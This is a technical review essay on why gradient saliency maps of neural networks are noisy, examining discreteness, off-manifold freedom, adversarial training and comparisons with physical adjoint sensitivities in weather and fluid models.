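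Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* describes models that agree at infinitely many points but have different gradients. Where the points are matters more than how many there are. Two functions can agree at every whole number and still have different slopes there, as with the ripple on the pixel grid. But two differentiable functions that agree at 0 and at 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on must have the same slope at 0, because those points get arbitrarily close to 0.

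| Where two models agree | What this fixes about the gradient |
|---|---|
| Exactly, throughout a region around the input | All of it |
| Exactly, on a smooth surface through the input | Only the part along the surface |
| Exactly, but only at isolated inputs | Nothing |
| Approximately, throughout a region | Nothing, unless something limits how fast the slope can change |

So if two models have the same output but different gradients, either the data do not fill the region around the input or the models agree only approximately. The shifted class scores are no exception, because the scores differ and only the probabilities agree.

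Approximate agreement leaves a surprising amount of freedom. Compare the function x with

x + 0.001 × sin(10000x)

The outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but the derivatives differ by up to 10:

| x | Difference in output | Derivative of x | Derivative with the ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.000157 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000314 | 0 | 1 | −9 |

The ripple gives the derivative the wrong sign at about 47 per cent of inputs, but it would hardly affect the results of a test of predictions. If the outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model chose between two answers at a cut-off of 0.5, the ripple could change at most 0.2 per cent of the answers. Unlike the sine example on the pixel grid, the ripple doesn't require valid inputs to fall where the sine is zero, so it works for a continuous x. Srinivas and Fleuret use a ripple of this kind to show that gradients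 of the loss have the same problem.

As a remedy, Srinivas proposes training models to be smooth, and a short calculation shows why that helps. Suppose two functions never differ by more than ε, and the slope of their difference changes by at most K per unit of distance. If that slope is s at some point, it needs a distance of at least s/K on each side to fall to zero. Over that stretch, the difference changes by at least s²/K. The total change can't exceed 2ε, so s is at most √(2εK). With ε = 0.001 and K = 1, the two derivatives can differ by no more than 0.045. For the ripple, K is 100,000 and the limit is about 14.

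Smoothness also limits how much gradients can differ because of gaps between valid inputs, and the limit is much tighter for pixels than for words. If two functions agree at two neighbouring inputs a distance d apart, their slopes along the line between the inputs can differ by at most Kd/2 at either input. With K = 1, this is about 0.002 for neighbouring grey levels, but 0.5 for two words whose embeddings are a distance of 1 apart.

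Training for robustness doesn't protect every explanation from manipulation. Heo and colleagues also redirected the GradCAM maps of a ResNet50 they had trained on adversarially altered images. However, GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer, and limiting how the network responds to its pixels need not control those gradients.

### Continuous data on a thin surface

Inputs can vary continuously and still leave most directions empty. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives a minimal example, in which a model forecasts the next value of a series from two earlier readings, x₁ and x₂. Suppose x₂ is always exactly half of x₁. The readings can take any value, but every possible input lies on a line. Now compare two models:

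f(x) = x₂

g(x) = x₂ + 0.5 × (x₂ − 0.5x₁)

The expression in brackets is zero for every possible input, so the models always make the same forecast. At (2, 1), for instance, both give 1, but the gradient of f is (0, 1) and the gradient of g is (−0.25, 1.5).

The study reports the absolute values of the corresponding scores for x₁, which are 0.00 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. SmoothGrad gave the same two scores, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP both gave 0.00 and 0.20. KernelSHAP doesn't compute a derivative, but it combines values of x₁ and x₂ that never occur together, so it also depends on how the model behaves off the line.

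According to the study, x₁ should score zero in both models because it adds nothing once x₂ is known. But each reading determines the other, so the same rule would also give x₂ a score of zero. The example establishes that the gradient can depend on behaviour that no possible input reveals, but it is less convincing about what the correct scores are.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how this could mislead a bank's customers. In its example, a model decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which are always 40 per cent of income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is always zero, the bank can add any multiple of it to the model without changing a decision. With a multiple of 1,000, the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. The gradient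 now makes gender look unimportant, although the model discriminates as before. Each weight correctly gives the effect of changing one feature alone, but no applicant's income can change while their taxes stay the same.

They also prove a theorem for data on a curved surface. Suppose the inputs have D features and the data can vary in only d independent ways. For any classifier with bounded derivatives, there is another that agrees with it exactly on the surface and whose gradient is close to any saliency map we choose. After rescaling both maps so that no score exceeds 0.5 in size, the mean squared error is at most d/D. This bound is small when d is much smaller than D, because the outputs on the surface determine the gradient only along it, and almost all directions point away from it. For example, if small photographs with 3,072 colour values could vary in only 30 independent ways, the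 error would be at most about 0.01.

In experiments on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose saliency maps showed the number 42, whatever the image. The maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. One altered model produced misleading maps with the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so the resistance of Integrated Gradients in the text experiments doesn't hold in general. The mean squared difference between the original and altered models' outputs was around 0.001, or typically about 0.03 in a probability, so the experiments don't demonstrate the exact agreement in the theorem. The images were also made of discrete pixel values.

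A further test by Anders and colleagues suggests that the surface matters. They estimated its direction at each image and removed the part of the gradient that pointed away from it, much as the simplex correction does for DNA letters. The original and altered models then had similar maps, so the alteration had mostly been in directions where there are no data. The projected maps were also less noisy, and they were harder to manipulate even when targeted directly. However, estimating the surface took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and the researchers considered ImageNet a challenge for future work.

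Projection makes the explanation unique, but the explanation still doesn't measure each feature's separate effect. In the forecasting example, projecting either gradient onto the line gives (0.4, 0.2), so x₁ scores twice as high as x₂ even though f doesn't use x₁. The scores describe how the forecast changes when both readings move together, which is the only way they can move.

Discrete data therefore allow two models to have identical outputs but different gradients, though discreteness isn't necessary. The same can happen with continuous data that lie on a thin surface, or without such a surface if the outputs match only approximately. The altered networks of Heo, Wang and Anders all matched the originals only approximately, so results like theirs don't by themselves show that discrete data are the cause.

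Discreteness may still have made the text models easier to alter. SmoothGrad averages out small-scale variations in the gradient, so an alteration can mislead it only by adding a slope that persists across the distance the noise covers. Such a slope changes the outputs for any valid inputs within that distance, but there may be none between word embeddings. Wang and colleagues misled SmoothGrad on text models with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 per cent of the top-5 accuracy of VGG19, an image model, when they tried to redirect its SmoothGrad maps. (Top-5 accuracy is how often the right category is among the model's five best guesses.) The contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of alteration, and BERT's own gradients may have been small enough for even a gentle slope to outweigh them.

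## Networks trained on the same pixels with cleaner gradients

Several groups have obtained much cleaner gradient maps by changing the network or its training while keeping the same images. If whole-number pixels were enough to make gradients noisy, these networks should have noisy gradients too. The success of adversarial training, the most popular change, is harder to interpret because it also trains the network on altered images, including some with pixel values between grey levels.

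### Irrelevant features that reach the output

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers had built attribution methods on three untested explanations of the noise: the network really relies on scattered pixels, the slope jumps at the kinks of ReLU units, or saturation hides important pixels. They propose instead that maps are noisy because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU unit passes a gradient back only if its own input was positive, so a background pixel can have a nonzero derivative only if active units connect it to the output through every layer. None of the four explanations involves discrete inputs.

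To show that a saliency map can highlight something useless, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same patch of random pixels. The trained network was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps gave the patch nonzero scores. Kim and colleagues call these maps untruthful. But because the patch was always the same, training didn't constrain how the network responds when it changes. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so filters that detect edges on an object will also respond to changes in the corner. The gradient may therefore correctly describe how changing the patch would affect the output, even though the patch is irrelevant to the task. A constant patch would leave the gradient just as unconstrained if pixels could take any value.

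In another test, Kim and colleagues marked the object in each of 100 images and switched off the network's intermediate activations in random order. Switching off activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class more than switching off those in the background. Yet the network seemed to pass on both kinds about equally often, though they judged this by eye and left the measurement to later work.

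Their remedy, RectGrad, needs no retraining. Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient R through a ReLU unit whenever the unit's activation a is positive. RectGrad lets it through only if

a × R > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen separately for each layer. Suppose three units have activations of 2, 1 and 0.1, and the gradients arriving at them are 0.5, 0.1 and 2. The products are 1, 0.1 and 0.2. Backpropagation lets all three gradients through, while RectGrad with τ = 0.5 keeps only the first. At the end, RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values and drops negative scores.

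Kim and colleagues tested the scores by removing pixels from CIFAR-10 images and training new networks on what was left. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

| Score | Accuracy after removing the highest-scoring pixels | Accuracy lost after removing the lowest-scoring pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
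| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The plain gradient did no better than random scores. RectGrad did much better in the second column, so the network contained enough information to produce a more useful map of the same pixels. But RectGrad's map is not the gradient. With τ = 0, it equals Guided Backprop times the input, and Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised network weights. To find out whether the gradient itself can be cleaner, researchers have to change the network.

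### Keeping the pixels with large or small gradients

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli compared networks with and without adversarial training. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top k per cent of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
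3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

If the new networks reach 60 per cent with the top pixels and 45 per cent with the bottom ones, the result is 15 points. Random rankings give zero on average. A negative result means that pixels with small gradients are more useful for classification than those with large gradients.

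With ordinary training, results were positive for a simple fully connected network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On Fashion MNIST, the same kind of network did no better than random at most values of k. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-category version of ImageNet, results were negative whenever k was below 40 per cent.

Adversarial training made the results positive for the fully connected networks at every k below 100 per cent, and largely corrected the ResNets' results too. On SVHN with k at 10 per cent, it improved the result by roughly 10 to 30 points. Training against larger attacks increased the difference on all four data sets. Adversarial training helped only rankings by the gradient's size, and rankings by signed gradient failed with either kind of training.

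DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn to use the same features as the original. The shape of the mask could also reveal the class, because the ranking comes from the gradient for the predicted class. If the top pixels trace the outline of a ship, a new network can recognise the outline whatever the pixels contain. Shah and colleagues therefore also made images in which they knew which half mattered.

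### A digit and a decoy

Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly. Blacking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the uninformative block, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

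Shah and colleagues attribute the misleading maps to *feature leakage*, in which the map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To check this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on this version clearly highlighted the digit and not the pattern below. The pixels were as discrete as before and the training was still ordinary, so discreteness can't explain why one set of maps was misleading and the other was not.

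A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions. If the signal is in the third position, the map highlights four empty positions just as strongly. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, one of the solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin behaves this way. Their proof allows small continuous noise at every position, so the problem doesn't require discrete inputs.

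The gradient of the sum is faithful by Potyka and colleagues' definition, because raising any of the five numbers would raise the output. It is misleading only when used to identify which part of this input produced the answer.

Adversarial training rules out the sum, because an attacker who can change each number by 0.35 can lower the signal from 1 to 0.65 and the other four numbers from 0 to −0.35. The total is then −0.75, which gives the wrong class. A safer rule counts only how far each number lies above 0.5 or below −0.5. After the same attack its output is 0.15, which still gives the right class, and its gradient at the original input is 1 at the third position and zero elsewhere. When Shah and colleagues trained networks against attacks of this size, the gradients highlighted only the position with the signal.

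### A penalty on large gradients

Adversarial training can also be understood as a penalty. It replaces each training image x with the altered image x + δ that raises the loss L the most, where no pixel value may change by more than ε. For small changes, the loss rises by about

Σᵢ δᵢ × ∂L/∂xᵢ

The attacker does best by changing every value by the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. Each term then becomes ε times the size of the derivative, so

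max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε × Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Minimising this means keeping both the ordinary loss and the sum of absolute derivatives (the L1 norm) small. For gradients of the same length, the sum is smaller when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their sums are 1 and 1.42. If the attacker's limit is instead the Euclidean distance between the two images, the penalty is ε times the gradient's length, which is the same for both gradients.

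*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) turns this approximation into a theorem for two-class problems and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the training set and the network grow without limit, and ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink to zero together, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest weighted sum of average L1 gradient norm and complexity. The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain loss functions, and the proof does not extend to most deep networks.

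The theorem assumes that inputs have a continuous probability density that is positive everywhere in the region considered, so there are no gaps between possible inputs. The penalty must therefore work in some way other than filling such gaps.

In an example with points in a plane, both classes are equally likely inside a central square, so no way of dividing the square is more accurate than another. A network given ordinary training on 1,000 points fitted their accidental labels and had a jagged boundary, while one trained with the penalty had a short, simple boundary. For training sets of 100 to 10,000 points, the penalised total of gradient and complexity was orders of magnitude larger after ordinary training. Any point in the plane was a possible input, but a finite training set still did not constrain how the network behaved between its points.

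Experiments on photographs fit the theory. For one-hidden-layer networks that told frogs from ships, Lunk and colleagues measured gradient sparsity on a scale from 0, where all derivatives have the same size, to 1, where only one is nonzero. Sparsity rose from about 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with attacks limited by Euclidean distance changed the size of the gradients but did not make them sparser, as the theory predicts. Even sparse maps had very few derivatives of exactly zero.

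### Gradients that follow the data

A penalty on size doesn't by itself explain why the remaining gradient looks like part of the image. One explanation starts from the idea that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that an attribution map makes sense to people only to the extent that it points along this surface. They measure this as

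(length of the part along the surface) / (length of the whole map)

A random map scores about √(k/d) if the surface has k dimensions and the images have d pixels. In one test, a generative network produced 1,024-pixel handwritten digits from ten numbers, so the researchers knew the surface exactly, and a random map would score about 0.1. A classifier trained on these digits was over 99 per cent accurate. The part of its gradient along the surface looked structured, while the rest consisted of unrelated spots.

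The plain gradient scored above random on all six data sets, but below Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. As ordinary training fitted the labels more closely, the gradient pointed less along the surface. Adversarial training avoided this and improved the score on every task. Bordt and colleagues caution that a saliency map that lies along the surface will always look structured but may not explain the decision.

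Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect this measure to robustness. If we add random noise u with a small standard deviation σ, the output changes by about ∇f · u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the part of the noise that points off the surface, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off it. Dividing the second by the first gives

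‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

This is also the share of the squared gradient that lies off the surface. For very small noise, a network's output is therefore unaffected by changes off the surface exactly when its gradient lies along the surface.

Adversarial training penalises gradients in every direction, but only changes along the surface help to classify real images, so the network has to keep responding to those changes and can respond less to others. In the earlier forecasting example, the shortest gradient that gives the right forecasts along the line is (0.4, 0.2), which projection also produced. Penalising gradient length during training can therefore have roughly the same effect as applying the corrections for DNA and image surfaces afterwards.

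Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained with adversarial training, random noise, or direct penalties on the gradient. They add that the network should respond only to the part of the surface that carries information about the class. If a photograph's background gives no information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog, the best possible classifier has no gradient there, even though changing the background could produce another natural photograph.

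### Does the remedy work by filling the gaps?

Someone who blames discreteness could argue that all the results from adversarial training arise because it fills the gaps between grey levels. Attacks usually change pixels by fractions of a grey level, so the network trains on values between the levels. This constrains its behaviour there, which is where they think the problem lies.

The 2025 study *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* avoids this difficulty by changing the network's activation function instead of the images. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with either ReLU or the smoother softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues had swapped in softplus only to compute the explanation, but here the softplus networks were trained with it from the start, so the plain gradient was the true gradient of the trained network.

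A saliency map's average spatial frequency measures how grainy it is, and is high when scores change sharply from one pixel to the next. For a convolutional network on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient's average frequency fell from 0.390 with ReLU to 0.202 with softplus. Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network lowered it only to 0.286. Across four image datasets, with ten random starts for each, sharper activation functions gave grainier maps on average.

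Discrete pixels were therefore not enough to produce the ReLU network's level of grain. They could still have contributed, since smooth units make it harder for a network's output to bend back and forth between grey levels. Low frequency also doesn't show that a saliency map is accurate, because a blurred map would score well too.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) includes a partial, apparently unintended test of whether discrete inputs make gradients noisy. Its adversarial training on Imagenette moved pixels in steps of two grey levels but limited the total change to one, so each step was cut back to exactly one level up or down. The attacked images therefore kept whole-number pixel values, unless resizing the photographs had already produced fractional ones. The gradient's sparsity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. On CIFAR-10,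 with changes of up to about 25 levels, it rose from 0.49 to 0.68. Training on values between the grey levels could explain the larger rise, but so could the much larger attacks.

Another problem with the reply is that a network is trained on very few of the valid images. A photograph with 150,528 colour values has at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ valid neighbours within one grey level, and almost none of them are in any training set. Ordinary training gives the network no more direct information about these neighbours than about the invalid images between them. The gaps between grey levels could matter only if something makes networks behave smoothly from one level to the next but erratically in between.

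Training with random noise smaller than one grey level would separate the two explanations. Each time an image is used in training, the researcher would add a random amount between −½ and +½ of a level to every colour value. Rounding would remove this noise, so it fills the gaps between levels without making neighbouring levels overlap. It also resembles the information lost when a camera rounds its measurements. Engineers often model this rounding error as uniform random noise, according to *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (2018). A second network would train with random changes of several whole levels, which keep every value at a whole level, and a third would train without noise.

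If the gaps between pixel levels make gradients noisy, the first network should have much cleaner gradients than the third, and whole-level noise should help less. If the network's output curves over several levels, whole-level noise should help and the smaller noise should help little. Comparing each derivative with the actual effect of a one-level change would show whether a cleaner map is also more accurate.

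The smaller noise would be strong enough to remove harmful ripples if they were widespread. If each of the 150,528 values carried the earlier ripple with a height of 0.01, the noise would typically shift the network's score by about 2.7. A shift that large could change many predictions, so training would tend to flatten the ripples. Researchers could check an existing network for such a shift without retraining it.

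No one appears to have published this experiment. Smilkov and colleagues came close when they found that adding noise during training cleans up saliency maps, and that combining it with SmoothGrad works best. Neither they nor Srinivas and colleagues tried to separate noise within a grey level from noise across several levels.

### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs the network's early activations. They measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels in stages, filling the holes from neighbouring pixels with a little noise, and recording how far performance fell. These are the results for the plain gradient, where higher is better for faithfulness:

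| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | Faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette | Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 much sparser and raised people's trust in the network's classifications, but it hardly changed the maps' measured faithfulness. When 65 graduate students rated maps from these two data sets on a five-point scale, their trust averaged 2.02 with ordinary training and 3.08 with adversarial training. Blurring raised it slightly further, to 3.14.

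The removal scores are an imperfect comparison because networks can differ in how well they handle missing pixels, regardless of their maps. DiffROAR showed a much larger benefit, but it measures whether the highlighted pixels help a newly trained network, not whether the original network used them. BlockMNIST is better evidence of a real improvement because the adversarially trained networks' gradients did not highlight a block the researchers knew to be useless.

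Bhusal and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training made explanations less stable relative to the network's output. They divided the relative change in a map by the change in the output, and this ratio rose with adversarial training on all three data sets, for example from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. The ratio may exaggerate the instability because a robust network's output changes less, which makes the denominator smaller. Sparse maps also have many scores near zero, where a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100 per cent. When they directly compared maps before and after adding noise to the image, adversarial training made the maps more stable.

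Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on Imagenette. The smaller attacks that Lunk and colleagues tried gave sparser gradients while keeping accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. But retraining produces a different network, which may rely on different features, so an auditor can't use its saliency map to explain why the original network made a particular decision.

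## Continuous inputs: signals, weather fields and internal activations

Gradients can be noisy even when the input is continuous, so discrete inputs can't be the only cause. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied networks whose only input is a real number. It measured the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. In a 24-layer ReLU network, the derivative looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

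### How depth shatters a gradient

With one hidden layer, the derivative changes more gradually. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the output at some input value bᵢ. In the simplest version, the derivative at x is the sum of the output weights of all the units whose kinks lie below x:

df/dx = Σ wᵢ over all i with bᵢ < x

If the kinks lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and the weights are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.4, the derivative is 0.3 just above 0, −0.2 just above 0.1 and 0.2 just above 0.2. With many units and random weights, the derivative changes like a random walk as the input increases, so nearby inputs still have similar derivatives.

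In a deep network, the derivative is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every unit along it is active. The more active paths two inputs share, the more similar their derivatives are. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs, as expected if the activations were independent. With L layers, each input then activates 1/2ᴸ of the paths, and 1/4ᴸ of the paths are active for both. The correlation between the two derivatives is the second fraction divided by the first, which is 1/2ᴸ.

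Residual connections slow the decline in correlation because part of the signal bypasses each layer. Each layer doubles the variance of the derivative but multiplies the covariance between the two inputs' derivatives by only 1½, so the correlation falls by a quarter per layer instead of by half.

| Layers | Correlation in a plain network | Correlation in a residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
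| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 |

Residual networks usually also rescale the values in each layer (batch normalisation), and some multiply what each layer adds by a small factor β. The correlation then falls much more slowly with the number of layers L, roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1.

These formulas describe typical pairs of inputs. Two inputs that are close enough activate exactly the same units and have the same derivative. In the 24-layer experiment, however, the derivatives of neighbouring inputs looked unrelated even though the inputs were only about 0.016 apart.

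A more serious limit is that the analysis covers only untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the shattering to decrease during training, but did not measure this. They found similar behaviour in untrained convolutional networks given CIFAR-10 photographs. But that test compared gradients for different photographs, so it doesn't show how much a saliency map changes between nearly identical images.

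The result still counts against a simple version of the discreteness claim. The networks had not been trained on any data, so gaps in the data could not have made their gradients noisy. Potyka and colleagues require a differentiable model, which a ReLU network is not, but replacing each ReLU with a sharp enough softplus would make the network differentiable and leave nearly the same derivative at almost every input. The gradient would then satisfy both of their definitions of faithfulness everywhere, because it would be accurate for small enough changes, but it would still be useless for predicting the effect of a change of 0.016.

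### A chaotic system with known derivatives

In science, inputs are often continuous measurements, and the equations behind them sometimes give the correct sensitivities. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

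The system is chaotic, so small differences in the starting state can grow quickly. Over time, the state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. On test data, its forecasts explained 99.99 per cent of the variance.

The equations also give the derivatives of the true forecast. In the first equation, for example, a small increase in y raises the rate of change of x by ten times as much. Following such effects through all 25 time steps of the forecast gives the *tangent-linear model*. For each starting state, it consists of nine numbers, each giving the effect of a small change in one starting value on one forecast value. Gradient saliency computes the corresponding nine numbers for the network.

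Higgs and colleagues also put the true derivatives into the formulas for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so that each kind of method had its own reference. Methods generally agreed well with their own reference. After the researchers excluded the smallest true sensitivities, the methods got the sign right in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. The sizes of their scores correlated with the reference at 0.86 to 0.99, leaving out one version of LRP. But scores from gradient saliency and gradient times input were almost uncorrelated with each other when signs were included. These two methods measure different things, so knowing the true equations does not make one of them the correct explanation.

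The network's sensitivities were least accurate inside the two lobes, where its forecasts were best. In the region between the lobes, small differences grow fast and decide which lobe the state enters next. Forecast errors were larger there, but the sensitivities were closer to the physical references. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can have many wrong sensitivities and still forecast well.

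Part of this pattern may come from measuring agreement by comparing the directions of the network's derivatives and the true ones. The true derivatives are larger between the lobes, so an error of the same absolute size changes their direction less. That would make the network's derivatives look worse in the lobes, even if its absolute errors were the same everywhere.

### Accurate forecasts with wrong sensitivities

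A tangent-linear model carries a small change forwards from the starting state to the forecast, while an *adjoint model* works backwards from one forecast quantity to the values that influenced it. Suppose the evening temperature rises by 0.5 degrees for each extra degree at noon, and the noon temperature by 0.4 degrees for each extra degree at dawn. Multiplying backwards from the evening gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 degrees for each extra degree at dawn. In a simulation with thousands of variables, one backward run gives the sensitivity of a chosen forecast quantity to every starting value. Weather centres have long used adjoints to find which observations matter most to a forecast. Backpropagation does the same calculation for a neural network, so the saliency map of a forecasting network is its adjoint sensitivity.

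*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks with the adjoint of the simulation that had produced their training data. The simulation described a fluid between a hot lower plate and a cold upper plate, on a grid of 128 by 64 points. The researchers trained all four networks on the same 50 runs with the same loss function and tested them on 20 new runs. FNO and AFNO process the fields as combinations of waves, while Swin Transformer and IFactFormer-RB use attention.

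All four gave stable forecasts for 100 steps, with average relative errors below about 0.12. Chen and colleagues then computed how sensitive the average temperature in a small target region, 20 steps ahead, was to the earlier temperatures and velocities.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of sensitivities | Cosine similarity to the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
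| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |

The relative error is the size of the difference between the two maps divided by the size of the adjoint's map. A map of all zeros would have an error of exactly 1. Three of the four networks had errors above 1, so their sensitivities were further from the correct ones than a map of zeros would be. Rescaling would hardly help, because a map with a cosine similarity of 0.3 has an error of at least 0.95 at any scale.

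Swin Transformer had the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the model with the worst forecasts. The adjoint showed a continuous band of mostly one sign, which traced the warm or cool fluid that would later reach the target. Swin Transformer's map broke this band into patches of both signs, with exaggerated values near the target. This map resembles the noisy saliency maps of photographs, even though temperature and velocity are continuous.

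The gradients were nevertheless faithful to the networks. When Chen and colleagues changed the starting state and ran each network again, its response closely matched what its gradient predicted. The physical simulation responded differently, so the networks had learned the wrong sensitivities, which the gradients showed accurately. The prediction of Potyka and colleagues therefore held in its narrow form, because the gradient described how the model responded to small changes. But a scientist who used the same maps to learn about the fluid would have been misled.

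Chen and colleagues point out that training on forecast error constrains a network's derivatives only indirectly. Each state consists of 24,576 numbers, which give the temperature and two velocity components at every grid point. The 50 training runs contained at most about 17,500 stored states, many of them nearly the same as the one before. This suggests that the derivatives were still free to vary in many directions the data left unexplored, as happens when continuous data lie on a thin surface.

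Tests on larger weather models have given mixed results. In one that Higgs and colleagues review, Baño-Medina and colleagues compared a neural weather model's gradients with the adjoint of a physical model for the storm Xynthia. Both identified the same narrow filament of moisture as the main driver of the storm's intensification. In another, Tian and colleagues found that the neural weather model GraphCast overestimated sensitivities to moisture by a factor of about ten and lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics. These comparisons are less controlled than the heated-fluid test because the neural and physical models differ in more than their derivatives.

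Real climate forecasts often have no adjoint to compare with. Chen and colleagues examined a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data. They averaged its gradients over 11 El Niño events and kept only the statistically significant values. The maps matched known precursors, such as early warming in the eastern Pacific and westerly winds, and predicted how the network responded when the researchers altered its inputs. These results support the average map more than the map for any single event, because averaging and filtering remove much of the noise that critics complain about.

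### Noise that moves a weather map

In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) tested gradient instability on a neural weather model for France. The model predicts 21 weather variables an hour ahead at points about 2.5 kilometres apart. The researchers computed the gradient of predicted rainfall over Paris with respect to the high-altitude west–east wind, then added random noise to that wind field and computed the gradient again.

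Up to a moderate level of noise, the forecast error changed by less than 1 per cent, but the map's centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 kilometres on average for one-hour forecasts. That is only four to six grid points on a map well over 1,000 kilometres wide, so the overall location was fairly stable, although the map's highest point moved further. To forecast five hours ahead, the model runs five times, one hour at a time, and each run after the first starts from the previous run's forecast. At five hours, the centre's shift reached about 115 kilometres, which is large enough to point a forecaster to a different region.

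Essafouri and colleagues argue that SmoothGrad is unsuitable when noise moves features. Suppose one noisy copy gives a peak at kilometre 10 and another gives the same peak at kilometre 20. SmoothGrad averages the maps point by point, which leaves two peaks of half the height. Their method, WassersteinGrad, finds the map that requires the least total movement of importance from all the copies' maps, with each movement weighted by the square of its distance. Here it gives a single peak at kilometre 15.

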